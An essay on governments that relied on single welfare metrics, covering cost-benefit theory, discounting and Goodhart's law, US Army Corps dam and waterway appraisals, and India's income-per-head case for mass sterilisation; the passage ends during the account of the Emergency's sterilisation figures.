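# What went wrong when governments ran on a single welfare metric

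## What a welfare metric is and how a government comes to run on one

A welfare metric is a single number meant to measure how well off a whole population is, or how much better off a decision makes it. Governments have used several kinds. American officials compared dams by their net benefit in dollars. Estimates of income per head were used to argue for mass sterilisation in India. England's health service has a limit on what it will normally pay for an extra year of healthy life, and Britain, New Zealand and Dubai have asked residents how satisfied they are with their lives.

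A single welfare metric is appealing because it gives a government a common unit for comparing different projects. A finance ministry that has to choose between a railway and a vaccine can use it to rank them and explain the ranking to whoever lost out. But no government has run wholly on one number. Ministers, courts and budgets always determined part of the outcome, and the metric's influence has varied widely between cases.

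### From Bentham's sum to the social welfare function

Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) gives the classic method for measuring welfare. Bentham, an English philosopher and legal reformer, thought that legislators aim at pleasure and the avoidance of pain, and so need a way to measure them. For one person, a pleasure varies in intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Bentham also counted its chance of leading to more pleasures, its chance of not leading to pains, and its extent, the number of people it reaches.

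To judge an act, Bentham adds up the pleasures and the pains of each person it affects and finds the balance for each. He then sets the total of the good balances against the total of the bad ones. He did not expect lawmakers to do this before every vote, but he wanted them to keep it in view, and thought their reasoning would be more exact the closer it came to this method. He also noted that buyers of land consider how long and how securely they will hold it, but never the intensity of the pleasure it will bring, because that depends on what each owner does with it. Later metrics mostly avoid this problem by using something observable, such as a price, in place of intensity.

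Economists now express the idea as a social welfare function, a rule for ranking possible outcomes, each represented by a list of numbers, one for each person. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, divide the method into a measure that converts each person's circumstances into a number that can be compared across people, a rule for ranking the lists, and a way of handling uncertainty. Nobody can describe whole lives, so analysts pick a few attributes to measure, such as income and health, and Adler and Decancq concede that the literature has no rigorous account of how many to include.

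### Three castaways and two camps

Aggregation means combining gains and losses to different people into one number, such as by adding or averaging them. In *Welfare-Consequentialism and Social Policy*, the Canadian law professor Noel Semple imagines three castaways who must camp together on either a beach or a plateau. Frances loves the sound of the waves, but George and Harriet hate the sand. The first three rows below give Semple's figures for the welfare each can expect over a lifetime, and the other rows are calculated from them.

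| | Beach | Plateau | Better camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frances | 8 | 3 | |
| George | 3 | 4 | |
| Harriet | 2 | 4 | |
| Sum | 13 | 11 | Beach |
| Average | 4.33 | 3.67 | Beach |
| Middle person | 3 | 4 | Plateau |
| Worst-off person | 2 | 3 | Plateau |
| Sum, worst-off person counted four times | 19 | 20 | Plateau |
| Sum without Frances | 5 | 8 | Plateau |

The beach is better by the sum, because Frances gains more there than the other two lose. The average gives the same ranking, as it always does when the number of people is fixed, but the two can disagree when the number changes. A fourth castaway living on the beach at a level of 3 would raise the sum to 16 but lower the average to 4, so the island is better without him by the average. Income per head also falls when someone with a below-average income joins the population, even if no one else's income changes.

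Many people think a gain should count for more when it goes to someone badly off. If the worst-off person's number counts double, the beach still wins, by 15 to 14. If it counts triple, the camps tie on 17, and if it counts four times, the plateau wins. No fact about the island determines which multiplier is right. At the extreme, only the worst-off person matters, a rule economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) treats this as the limiting case of a family of rules that judge a population by the person at a chosen rank, where a lower rank expresses a stronger dislike of inequality. One such rule judges by the middle person. It also favours the plateau, and would still do so if Frances's life on the beach were worth 800.

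Now suppose that Frances is a foreigner and the camp's rules count only citizens. The sum is then 5 for the beach and 8 for the plateau, so the ranking flips although nobody's life has changed. Whether a person's gains and losses enter the calculation at all is called the question of standing. *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis* (Whittington and MacRae, 1986) lists foreigners, illegal immigrants, fetuses and criminals as problem cases, and also raises future generations and nonhuman entities. *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes the guidance from most government agencies as permissive or vague, which leaves much of the decision to whoever does the calculation.

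### Cost-benefit analysis and the compensation test

All of this assumes that one person's 8 and another's 4 are on the same scale. By the 1930s many economists doubted that anyone could establish this. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the task to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that work on different principles. An economist could weight and combine the readings, but Hicks saw no reason to prefer one set of weights, and equal weights were "just one possible system of weights like the rest".

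Nicholas Kaldor had offered a way round the problem a few months earlier. The example, according to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, was Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had protected landlords from imported grain. Roy Harrod had argued that the community's gain outweighed the landlords' loss only if everyone counted as equal in some sense. Kaldor replied that the comparison was unnecessary, because a change is an improvement if the winners could more than compensate the losers.

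A government applies this test through cost-benefit analysis, which states all the effects of a decision in money and supports it if the gains exceed the losses, whoever receives them. Suppose Frances would pay up to 100 coins to camp on the beach, and George and Harriet would each accept it for 30. The gains exceed the losses by 40 coins, so the beach passes. If Frances gives the other two their 60 coins, everyone is better off. But the test doesn't require her to pay them, and the beach passes even if she keeps her money.

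Kaldor considered whether the losers should actually be paid "a political question" (quoted in Cayford, 2023, *The Costly Betrayal of Cost-Benefit's Promise*). Hicks also found no general principle for deciding this, though he observed that reform without compensation had accumulated "a roll of victims". Cayford objects that we can learn nothing about welfare from compensation that nobody pays. Janet, for example, has only a pie to eat today, but she needs bus fare so badly that she would sell it for less than a dollar. Albert is well fed and would pay a little more than a dollar for it. Taking the pie from Janet and giving it to Albert for nothing passes the test, but it leaves Janet miserable for a trivial gain to Albert.

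This seems right. The test avoids comparing people only if a dollar means the same to each of them, which is itself a comparison. Cayford's history is less convincing. He says Kaldor and Hicks thought compensation had to actually be paid, and that later economists dropped the requirement. Hicks did want economists to consider reform and compensation together, but he defined an acceptable reform as one that would allow compensation, and he denied there was any reason to always pay it.

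What people will pay also depends on how much money they have. If Frances had come ashore with only 50 coins, the beach would have failed the test, however much she loved the waves. *What is the General Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) discusses a review of criminal-justice policy whose two authors accept that an analysis based on willingness to pay would move police from a poor neighbourhood to a rich one. They still defend the method because the winners could in principle compensate the losers. Hicks has a better defence, which is that few measures that raise output would get a fair hearing if each had to wait for agreement about who deserves what, and that governments can use taxes to deal with distribution. The strength of that defence depends on whether governments do use taxes this way.

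Another remedy is a distributional weight, a multiplier that makes a dollar count for more when it goes to a poorer person. The British Treasury includes one in the Green Book, its manual for appraising public projects. It divides a typical income by the recipient's income and raises the result to the power 1.3. A pound for someone on half the typical income therefore counts about two and a half times. The power is a choice, like the multiplier in the island example. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report to the Treasury, recommends 1.25 instead.

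### Discounting

Costs often come now and benefits decades later. Analysts put them on one footing with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce future gains and losses to compare them with present ones. For a net benefit that arrives in year *t*, with a discount rate *r*, the formula is:

present value = net benefit in year *t* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets the standard British discount rate at 3.5% for the first 30 years. At that rate, £1 million arriving in 30 years is worth about £356,000 today (£1 million ÷ 1.035^30).

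The 3.5% rate is the sum of three judgements: half a percentage point for impatience, one point for the risk of catastrophe, and two points because people are expected to be richer later and so get less out of an extra pound. HM Treasury leaves out those two points for effects on health, reasoning that a year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. At the remaining 1.5%, £1 million of health benefits in 30 years counts as about £640,000 today.

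Freeman and Groom would lower the general rate to 3%, which raises the original £356,000 to £412,000. In the United States, *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, uses 7% to compare costs and savings from different years. At 7%, the million shrinks to about £131,000. The choice of rate alone can easily decide whether a project with early costs and late benefits passes or fails.

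For projects that run beyond 50 years, HM Treasury currently asks officials to repeat the present value calculation with impatience set to zero. Freeman and Groom would end such repeat calculations. They think a present value should be "a single number, reflecting HM Treasury's single best view" of social welfare, and that officials should show the undiscounted figures separately so that people can argue about fairness between generations.

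### Proxies, gaming and Goodhart's law

Nobody can observe welfare directly, so every metric relies on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. A proxy can mislead even when nobody behaves badly. In *Beyond GDP*, Fleurbaey (2008) shows how social welfare can be written as average income multiplied by a fraction that falls as incomes become more unequal. A government that watches only the average ignores that inequality. Life satisfaction, a person's own rating of how satisfied they are with their life, leaves out how long people live because, as Semple points out, they don't know this when they answer.

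Gaming means improving the reported number without improving what it is meant to measure. Goodhart's law, which people often apply to all gaming, began as a narrower point about monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped show that the amount of money people held had a fairly stable relation to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for scrapping its direct limits on lending in 1971, since it suggested that interest rates alone should keep money under control. Banks, now free to compete, raised the rates they paid on large deposits until some borrowers could profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Broad money, the measure the Bank had chosen to watch, then grew far faster than the estimated relation implied, although the relation for a narrower measure, which the Bank was not relying on, held up.

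In a paper for a 1975 conference in Australia, Goodhart turned this into a half-joking rule that any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The banks had responded to new rules without falsifying any figures, and a relationship that had held under the old rules stopped holding. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the broader and better-known version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

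### How a number comes to govern

A government usually comes to run on a welfare metric in three steps. First, someone measures it. Next, someone writes it into a rule, such as a statute or a manual, which fixes who counts, how to add up their welfare and what discount rate to use. Finally, someone ties the result to money, approval or careers, which gives many people a strong reason to distort it. A statistic that is only measured may inform an argument, but few people have much reason to distort it.

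A government can change one step and leave the others alone. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, from June 2026, reports that the new manual ensures decisions no longer rest "solely on single metrics" such as the ratio of benefits to costs, which implies that some decisions used to. The valuation methods have largely survived. The Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* describes a reform of emphasis and application that leaves welfare-based cost-benefit analysis in place. In the United States, the White House budget office issued new cost-benefit guidance in 2023 and began applying it to proposed regulations in March 2024. It withdrew the guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records.

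### The choice of cases

The following sections cover eight regimes, ranging from American dams to surveys of life satisfaction. Each had an explicit number, a decision that depended on it and documented results. Requiring documented results biases the selection towards failure, because scandals produce audits, lawsuits and commissions of inquiry, while a metric that helps an official turn down a bad project may leave only a memo. To offset this, the eight include some weak uses, such as Bhutan's happiness index, which had rather little influence on decisions, and some fairly successful ones, such as England's price limit for a year of healthy life. This only partly corrects the bias, so the share of failures among the eight does not show how often welfare metrics fail in general.

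## American dams and waterways, where benefits had to exceed costs

The United States wrote a cost-benefit test into law three years before Kaldor and Hicks published their arguments about compensation. In the *Flood Control Act, 1936*, Congress declared flood control a proper federal activity and said that the government should take part in a project if the benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue" exceeded the estimated costs. The clause also required that people's lives and "social security" would suffer without the project, but it gave no way to measure this, and the comparison of benefits with costs became the working test.

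Members of Congress habitually traded votes for dams and harbours in one another's districts, and federal flood control gave them much more to trade. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) quotes the historian Theodore Porter, who called the Act a heroic effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits". The Army Corps of Engineers, which plans and builds federal dams, levees and locks, had to apply the test. It already had some practice, since Congress had told it in 1927 to study every major river basin, and its engineers had used rough tallies of benefits and costs to keep the growing list of projects in check.

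To apply the test, the Corps estimates a project's annual benefits, such as avoided flood damage or cheaper shipping. It discounts the benefits and costs to present values, then divides the benefits by the costs. A project with a benefit-cost ratio above 1 passes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Benefit-Cost Analysis and the Discount Rate for the Corps of Engineers*, the Corps then asks Congress to authorise construction. Congress still has to approve the money, and it can fund a project that the Corps' own superiors doubt. The ratio has therefore served mainly as a requirement for winning the Corps' recommendation.

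Outsiders usually accepted the Corps' figures on its authority until about 1940, according to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. Then utilities and railways, which stood to lose business to federal hydropower and barges, began to attack the figures. The decisive fights were with rival agencies, especially the Department of Agriculture and the Bureau of Reclamation, which builds irrigation dams in the West.

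The agencies used different interest rates to convert uneven benefits into a yearly average. At mid-century, the Corps generally used 4 to 5%, Reclamation 2.5% and Agriculture 2%. A joint subcommittee began work on common methods in 1946 and published them as *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950).

Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, treats cost-benefit analysis as an answer to distrust. An agency that follows a fixed, impersonal rule is harder to accuse of favouritism. This convincingly explains why engineers took up the method before economists did. But the rule protects an agency from its critics just as well when the inputs are wrong, as long as nobody checks them.

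### Raising the ratio without changing the dam

A hypothetical dam costs $100 million, all paid at the start. Each year for 50 years, it yields $4.5 million, after upkeep, in avoided flood damage and cheaper shipping. The table applies the discounting formula from the previous section at two rates.

| Discount rate | First year's benefit today | Fiftieth year's benefit today | All 50 years today | Ratio |
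|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25% | $4.36m | $0.91m | $110.5m | 1.10 |
| 4.75% | $4.30m | $0.44m | $85.4m | 0.85 |

The dam's benefits exceed its costs at the lower discount rate but not at the higher one. Raising the rate hardly changes the value of the first year's benefit, but it halves the value of the fiftieth year's. Low rates therefore favour dams, which cost a lot upfront and pay back slowly.

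Both rates come from the Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026). Agencies must base their rate on the average yield of long-term Treasury bonds, which was 4.733%, rounded to 4.75%. But the rate can't change by more than a quarter of a percentage point a year, and it was 3% the year before, so the rate for fiscal 2026 is 3.25%. If yields stay where they are, the official rate will take six more years to reach 4.75%. The limit helps dams in 2026, though after a fall in yields it would keep the rate too high.

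A project that passes still has to compete for funding, because Congress faces more demand for Corps projects than the agency's funds can cover. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Economic Guidance Memorandum, 25-01* (2024) notes that the interest rate for ranking projects in the budget comes from separate guidance. The same dam can therefore have two benefit-cost ratios. At 7%, the rate OIRA uses for regulations, the example would have a ratio of only 0.62.

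Forecasts can change the ratio just as much. If planners have to use 4.75% but predict that shipping will grow and total benefits will rise by 1% a year instead of staying flat, the ratio rises from 0.85 to 1.01. If they instead assume no growth in shipping but forecast 100,000 visits a year to the new lake, worth $10 each, they add $1 million a year in benefits and the ratio rises to 1.04. Nobody can check either forecast until long after the dam is built.

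Planners could also be tempted to count indirect benefits, such as the wages and profits of a cannery that opens beside the dam. But the cannery may have moved from another valley, in which case the country has gained little. The argument for counting such effects was stronger in 1936, when many of the workers would otherwise have been unemployed. The GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the methods of the Corps, Reclamation and the Soil Conservation Service, and urged them to agree on more specific criteria for accepting and valuing benefits (GAO 1978).

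### The Mississippi locks

Many locks on the upper Mississippi are 600 feet long, but a typical string of 15 barges is 1,200 feet, so crews have to split it and send it through in two parts. A Corps official told The Environment Report, in *Validity of Corps Study Questioned*, that this takes about 90 minutes, compared with 30 for a single passage. In 1993 the Corps began studying whether to build longer locks, and the study cost more than $50 million. The value of the time saved depended on how much grain would travel by barge over the next 50 years, so the answer depended heavily on traffic forecasts.

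Donald Sweeney, who had worked for the Corps for 22 years, led the economic analysis. McLeod's *Did the Corps Cook the Books?* reports that five years of research did not support the expansion, and that Sweeney's superiors campaigned to change the results. In February 2000 Sweeney took the matter to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistle-blowers. He alleged that officials had manipulated key variables to justify unnecessary work that might cost more than $1 billion.

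The Army's inspector general investigated and largely agreed. Government Executive reported in *Army IG says Corps of Engineers rigged data on huge project* (2000) that top officials had changed data in the cost-benefit analysis. The inspector general also found "strong indications" that a bias towards large construction projects might extend throughout the Corps.

The project continued despite the finding. John Paul Woodley, the civilian in charge of the Corps, called the economic case "uncertain" and "inconsistent" in MPR News' *Locks and dams project moves ahead, hesitantly* (2006). He said the Corps lacked the tools to judge whether the locks were a good investment. Some independent economists expected a return of as little as five cents on the dollar. Congress still authorised longer locks in 2007.

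### The Delaware channel

The Corps wanted to deepen the Delaware River ship channel from 40 feet to 45 along 102.5 miles, from the mouth of Delaware Bay to Philadelphia and Camden. Its 1998 analysis put the benefits at $40.1 million a year and the costs at $28.8 million, a ratio of 1.39. About 80% of the benefits were expected to come from cheaper imports of crude oil. GAO's *Delaware River Deepening Project* (2002) reviewed the analysis line by line and found credible support for only $13.3 million a year in benefits, a ratio of 0.46 against the same costs.

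Miscalculations accounted for $8.6 million of the difference. For oil from West Africa, the data implied growth of 5.8% a year up to 2000 and 1.4% a year for the next five years. The Corps applied 5.8% throughout, which made its forecast for 2005 about 24% too high. It repeated the mistake elsewhere, and in total this put its estimate off by $4.4 million a year. A further $4.7 million came from an error that the Corps never fully explained. The project's economist called it a computer error, perhaps from moving files between programs.

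Invalid assumptions added another $9.4 million. Large tankers had to stop in the bay and pump some oil into smaller vessels before going upriver. A deeper channel would save some of that time at the end of the voyage, but the Corps also counted a saving at the port of departure. For certain tankers, the Corps claimed benefits for all 137 combinations of ship and route, though in its own model only 32 would need more than 40 feet of water. It also assumed that ships from Australia travelled 3,600 nautical miles to Philadelphia. The distance through the Panama Canal is about 10,000, and ships using the canal could not sit deep enough in the water to gain much from a 45-foot channel.

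The remaining $8.8 million came from old data, much of it collected between 1985 and 1991. The Corps still counted benefits from scrap metal, coal and iron ore after the trade had shrunk. It also used different discount rates for coal benefits (8.75%) and oil benefits (7.625%), although correcting its discounting changed the result by only $0.4 million.

GAO thought nobody could know the true ratio without a complete reanalysis, and it did not present 0.46 as that figure. It noted that the Corps had left out some cargo that might benefit, such as iron and steel, whose imports had risen about sevenfold in ten years. It also did not report that anyone had ordered the staff to change data, as had happened on the Mississippi. But honest mistakes should fall on both sides, and most of these inflated the benefits. One error, over which year's prices to use, had understated the benefits by $0.9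 million, while the others overstated them by many times as much. GAO's *Corps of Engineers*, testimony on four projects and actions, described planning studies "fraught with errors, mistakes, and miscalculations" that generally understated costs and overstated benefits. A likely reason is that staff look harder for mistakes when a result threatens a project than when it supports one.

GAO also questioned why the Corps had credited all the savings to Americans when most of the ships on the Delaware were foreign-owned. The 1936 Act counted benefits to anyone, but the later planning rules set the goal of national economic development. GAO argued that if foreign shipowners kept part of the savings, the Corps had overstated the contribution to that goal. The Corps objected to removing foreign gains from the total. Sixty-six years after the Act, the two agencies still disagreed about whose benefits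 counted.

The Corps suspended part of its work in April 2002 and finished a new analysis in 2004. GAO found in 2010 that the new analysis had fixed many of the earlier faults, but that decision-makers still lacked enough current information about the market. Dredging began in March 2010. By then the Corps was claiming $24.2 million a year in benefits and a return of $1.35 on each dollar, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *GAO report fuels both sides in dredging dispute* (2010). The claimed benefits had fallen by two-fifths, but the ratio had almost returned to its original level. The Corps had also lowered its estimate of how much it would have to dredge.

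### The flooding of Fort Berthold

The Garrison Dam in North Dakota caused a problem that better arithmetic would not have solved. Congress approved the dam in 1944 as part of a plan to control the Missouri River. In April 1946 the Corps began work on the Fort Berthold reservation, home to the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara. The reservoir took 152,360 acres, more than a quarter of the reservation, and cut the rest into five sections. It forced 325 families to move, about 80% of the tribes' members, though Cultural Survival, an organisation that campaigns for indigenous peoples, puts the share above 90%.

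The tribes had been successful ranchers and farmers, and they lost 94% of their agricultural land. The river bottoms had also supplied them with fuel and game. The National Library of Medicine's *1953* also lists the hospital and the tribal headquarters among the losses. George Gillette, the tribal chairman, wept when the sale was signed in 1948 and said the tribes were signing "with a heavy heart".

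Congress paid the tribes about $12.6 million in 1949, or roughly $83 an acre. Decades later a federal advisory committee recommended much more, based on estimates by the tribes' consultants. GAO's *Indian Issues* (1991) judged those estimates too high because they relied on overly optimistic assumptions about the economy before the dam. GAO proposed instead taking the difference between the tribes' final asking price and what Congress paid, then adjusting it for inflation and interest. It described this method again in later testimony. In 1992 Congress authorised a further $149.2 million.

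That method is easier to audit than a reconstruction of an economy that no longer exists, but it measures how much less the tribes received than they asked for, not how much welfare they lost. The tribes were bargaining after construction had begun, when they could no longer refuse, so their asking price may have been far below what they would have accepted to give up the valley freely.

The losses had little chance of affecting the original calculation. The 1936 Act compared benefits to anyone with only the "estimated costs", which in practice counted a displaced community's losses as what the government expected to pay for land and relocation. The calculation therefore included the land that the people of Fort Berthold sold, but left out the ties between neighbours whom the reservoir scattered, because those ties had no price. The settlement also came five years after Congress had approved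 the dam, too late for its size to influence the decision.

Even at a fair price, the dam's benefits might have exceeded its costs. It was meant to protect cities and farms far downstream, and a project that ruins a small community will pass a test that adds up gains and losses if enough other people benefit. Compensation at Fort Berthold was not purely hypothetical, but the government took more than forty years to approve most of the money, and many of those who had lost their homes had died by then.

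### What the test achieved

One defense of the test is that, before it existed, members of Congress traded votes over projects without any estimate that an outsider could check. Because the Corps normally recommends a project only if it passes, the test can stop weak proposals before they reach Congress. The Mississippi scandal is evidence that the test had some force, since nobody would have needed to change Sweeney's data if the Corps could have recommended longer locks on its engineers' word alone.

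The written calculation also gave critics something to attack. GAO could correct the Delaware figures because the Corps had recorded its distances, growth rates and shipping costs. After Sweeney's disclosure, the Defense Department asked for an outside review of the economics and barge forecasts, published as the National Academies' *Inland Navigation System Planning* (2001). Porter's history helps explain this. Agencies adopted common rules to protect themselves from rivals, but those rivals, and later auditors and whistle-blowers, could then hold the agencies to the rules.

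An open calculation has the benefit that others can check it, but only if they have the skill and access to do so. Reviewers at the district, division and headquarters levels all missed the Delaware project's main errors, and GAO's report came ten years after Congress had authorised the project. Openness also doesn't help people whose losses are left out of the calculation. Even a perfect audit of the Garrison Dam's benefit-cost ratio would have missed most of what Fort Berthold lost.

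### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The Corps no longer has to rely on a single dollar figure. Under a rule published in December 2024, *Corps of Engineers Agency Specific Procedures* (2024), planners are to maximise "net public benefits", which include economic, environmental and social effects. They should put a dollar value on these effects where they can, count others where possible, and describe the rest in words. They must leave out regional gains that are offset by losses elsewhere in the country, which addresses the cannery problem. They may examine who gains and loses, for example by weighting effects by income. The rule's section on *Objectives and applicability* was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-July 2026.

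A broader objective makes it harder to reject a project for failing one test, since planners can argue that unpriced benefits make up the difference. But the Department of the Army's *Interim Federal Interest Determination (FID) Guidance* (2026), issued in May, still requires an early check of whether benefits are reasonably likely to exceed costs. Officials have 45 days and at most $100,000 to complete it. A full study may then take no more than three years and $3 million, a small fraction of what the Mississippi study cost.

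These limits are part of a drive for speed that the Army began in February 2026. In its memos, the Army ranked work by type, with life safety first and navigation well ahead of local infrastructure, according to ESA (2026), an environmental consultancy. The Army also ordered a review of the Corps' checks on its own studies, including independent peer review, to remove outdated or duplicate steps. Shorter studies would have less time to become outdated, which was one of the faults on the Delaware. Cutting independent review would be riskier, because the Corps' internal reviewers missed many errors on the Delaware. Congress may loosen the limits. A House bill would replace them with deadlines for each study, but it was still pending in September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army Corps Provisions in Water Resources Development Act of 2026* (2026).

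Under the 2024 rule, tribal treaty rights also limit what planners may propose. Planners should discard any plan that affects those rights as soon as they discover the conflict, before weighing the plan's benefits against its costs. This would apply today to a reservoir on treaty land, however high its benefit-cost ratio, although the Army's civil works chief can grant exceptions to any of the rule's requirements.

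## Income per head and mass sterilisation in India

In the 1960s Stephen Enke, an economist in Washington, applied cost-benefit analysis to births. He concluded that in poor countries a dollar spent on preventing births could raise output per head about a hundred times as much as a dollar spent on factories. A decade later, Indian officials carried out more than eight million sterilisations in a single year, many of them under threat, and the country's leaders defended the campaign as necessary for economic progress.

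India had a birth-control programme long before Enke wrote, and he wanted only volunteers to be sterilised, so the campaign did not simply put his calculation into practice. Raising income per head was a reason for the campaign, but officials had to meet a quota of operations.

### A hundred times better than a factory

Output per head is a country's output divided by its population, so a government can raise it by increasing output or by having fewer people. Enke's *The Economic Aspects of Slowing Population Growth* (1966) compared the two approaches for an imaginary country with 5 million people and an output of $500 million a year, or $100 per person.

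Suppose the government puts $500,000 a year into factories for ten years, and the factories return 15% a year. By the end, the $5 million investment adds $750,000 to annual output, or 0.15% of the original $500 million. If the government instead spends the same money on contraception, mainly intrauterine devices, at $1 per participant per year, it can pay for 500,000 participants a year. If each would otherwise have had 0.15 births a year, the programme prevents 75,000 births a year and 750,000 over the decade, or 15% of the original population of 5 million. Since 15% is a hundred times 0.15%, Enke called birth prevention a hundred times as effective. The factories raise income per head from $100 to $100.15, while contraception raises it to about $117.65.

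Other assumptions about fertility and returns gave ratios from 50 to 250. Enke thought a national programme would cost about 10 cents per inhabitant per year. For India this came to $47 million, or 1.2% of the development budget. He was astonished that 1% of a country's development spending might do as much for income per head as the other 99%.

He also worked out how much a government could afford to pay people. In a country with an income of $100 per head, he valued a vasectomy at $275 if the man's wife was 25 and $148 if she was 35, because an older woman would probably have fewer children after that point. He suggested bonuses of between $148 and $260, well over a year's income. But he thought that birth control could usefully absorb only about a twenty-fifth as much money as ordinary investment, and that a free society could spend it only on adults who wanted fewer children and volunteered.

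### What the sum leaves out

The ten-year comparison ends before any of the prevented children would have started work, so it counts what they would have consumed but not what they would have produced. When Enke valued a single birth, he included the person's working years, but a high discount rate had almost the same effect as leaving them out. He put a child's consumption up to the age of 15 at $280 in present value. Between 15 and 55 the same person would produce $840 more than they consumed, but discounted to the date of birth at 15%, this surplus is worth only $17. Preventing the birth therefore seems to save society about $263.

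Livingstone (1975), in *What Do Economists Really Know About Population?*, objected that 15% was the return on a poor country's best projects, and that later ones might earn only 3%. Discounted at 3%, the $840 is worth about $310 if it is spread evenly over the working years. A lower rate also raises the present value of what the child consumes, so it doesn't automatically reverse Enke's result, but the worker's future output is no longer negligible. Livingstone also cited the economist Julian Simon's warning that, by Enke's logic, a country would do best over the next 15 years if it had no babies at all, but 25 or 30 years later it would have hardly any workers to support everyone else.

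Contraception could cost several times more than in Enke's main example and still raise income per head by more than the same money spent on factories. That example implies a cost of $6.67 per prevented birth, which makes contraception 100 times as effective. At $25 to $30, an estimate Livingstone cited for a programme in Taiwan, it would be 22 to 27 times as effective. But the highest estimate he reported was over $7,000, and at that price the factories would do about ten times better. The low figures assumed that people would come forward without much persuasion.

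A more basic problem is that many parents want children. Enke's aim was to maximise income per head for people already alive. Livingstone thought this treated every future child as a slave, and he quoted Harvey Leibenstein's comparison with a farmer deciding how many cows to keep. If a self-sufficient family of four lives on $400 a year and the parents have a third child, the family's income per head falls from $100 to $80, even though nobody outside the family loses anything and the parents may be delighted. Enke later agreed that he should have counted the value of children to their parents, but he still left it out of his later models.

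He also left out the value of the prevented lives to the people who would have lived them. This can be defended on the grounds that someone who never exists loses nothing. Livingstone accepted that the omission had some justification, but found it inconsistent with the usual practice of considering future generations when choosing a discount rate. He also noted that the same calculation, applied earlier, would have justified preventing the births of many of the living people whose incomes it was supposed to raise.

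An average can even rise when nobody gains. Suppose that 750,000 of the poorest people in Enke's imaginary country each produce and consume $50 a year. Without them, output would be $462.5 million and the population 4.25 million, so income per head would be almost $109 instead of $100, though none of the remaining people would be richer. This is the castaway problem from the first section on a national scale, and it gives a government that watches only the average a reason to prefer having fewer poor people over making them richer. Total income would have the opposite problem, because any birth that added to output would count as an improvement, however poor everyone became.

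Enke's insistence on volunteers partly makes up for these omissions. If parents understand contraception and choose to use it, they presumably don't want another child enough to bear the cost. Livingstone accepted that Enke's calculations might be justified for programmes that only informed people. Such programmes had plenty of scope, because in surveys from eight countries at least two-thirds of parents with four children wanted no more. But the calculation doesn't count what parents lose when they haven't consented, so it can't justify forcing them.

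Pelras and Renk (2022), in *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations*, cite the historian Marika Vicziany's finding that most of the Indian men who had vasectomies before the Emergency were poor and illiterate. Sterilisations rose when payments for the operation were high or harvests were bad, and fell when the government cut the payments. Some of these men may have wanted smaller families, but many probably just needed the money.

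### From Washington to Delhi

President Lyndon Johnson made a similar claim before Enke's article appeared in March 1966. He told the United Nations in San Francisco in June 1965 that less than $5 invested in population control was worth $100 invested in economic growth. That August he referred to the speech in his *Letter to Secretary General U Thant* (1965), which promised American support for bringing the world's population into balance with its resources. Johnson's source might have been Enke's earlier work, since Enke had written in 1960 about paying people to limit births.

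The World Bank gave India $66 million between 1972 and 1980 to support its sterilisation programmes, according to *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026). The Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package* quotes a remark that the Indian government did whatever the Ford Foundation told it to do about family planning. However, people close to foundations have reason to exaggerate the foundations' influence, and the policy had Indian origins that predated this foreign involvement.

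In 1945, an official inquiry into the Bengal famine warned about population growth. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, announced a national family-planning programme in 1951. According to *Population Policies and Programmes Since Independence*, the inquiry's secretary introduced a family-planning programme with strong incentives in Madras in 1954. The national programme carried out its first sterilisations in 1956.

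There is better evidence that a 1958 study by Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover influenced Indian policy makers. The World Bank had commissioned them in the 1950s to model India's population and economy. In their model, income per head after 30 years was 38% to 48% higher if fertility fell than if it stayed high. Like Enke, they reasoned that fewer children would leave more money to invest, but they followed the economy over decades instead of discounting the future at 15%. Pelras and Renk describe the study as very influential among Indian policy makers.

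Williams (2014), in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, used the archive of the later official inquiry to argue that the government intended sterilisation as a technical fix for poverty. By the 1970s, politicians took it for granted that development required population control. This suggests that the belief that fewer births would raise income per head helped make sterilisation a priority, but there is no good evidence that Enke's ratio determined any decision in India.

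Income per head also played little part in the daily running of the programme. From 1966–67 the central government chose a desired fall in the birth rate and converted it into yearly targets for each state and type of contraception. The number of sterilisations became a proxy for births prevented, which was a proxy for higher incomes.

### The Emergency

In June 1975 a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice. Later that month she declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Her younger son Sanjay, who held no government post, gained great power over officials. In February 1976 he announced his own programme, with family planning as its first item. Without it, he argued, "all our industrial, economic, and agricultural progress would be of no use". In April the central government told the states they could make sterilisation compulsory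 by law.

After Indira Gandhi lost power in 1977, the new government appointed J. C. Shah, a retired chief justice, to investigate abuses during the Emergency. The Indian Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025), an answer to a parliamentary question, gives the figures from his report. In 1975–76 the states performed 2,624,755 sterilisations against a target of 2,485,000. For 1976–77 the government raised the target to 4,255,500, and the states performed 8,132,209. The excess varied widely, as this selection shows.

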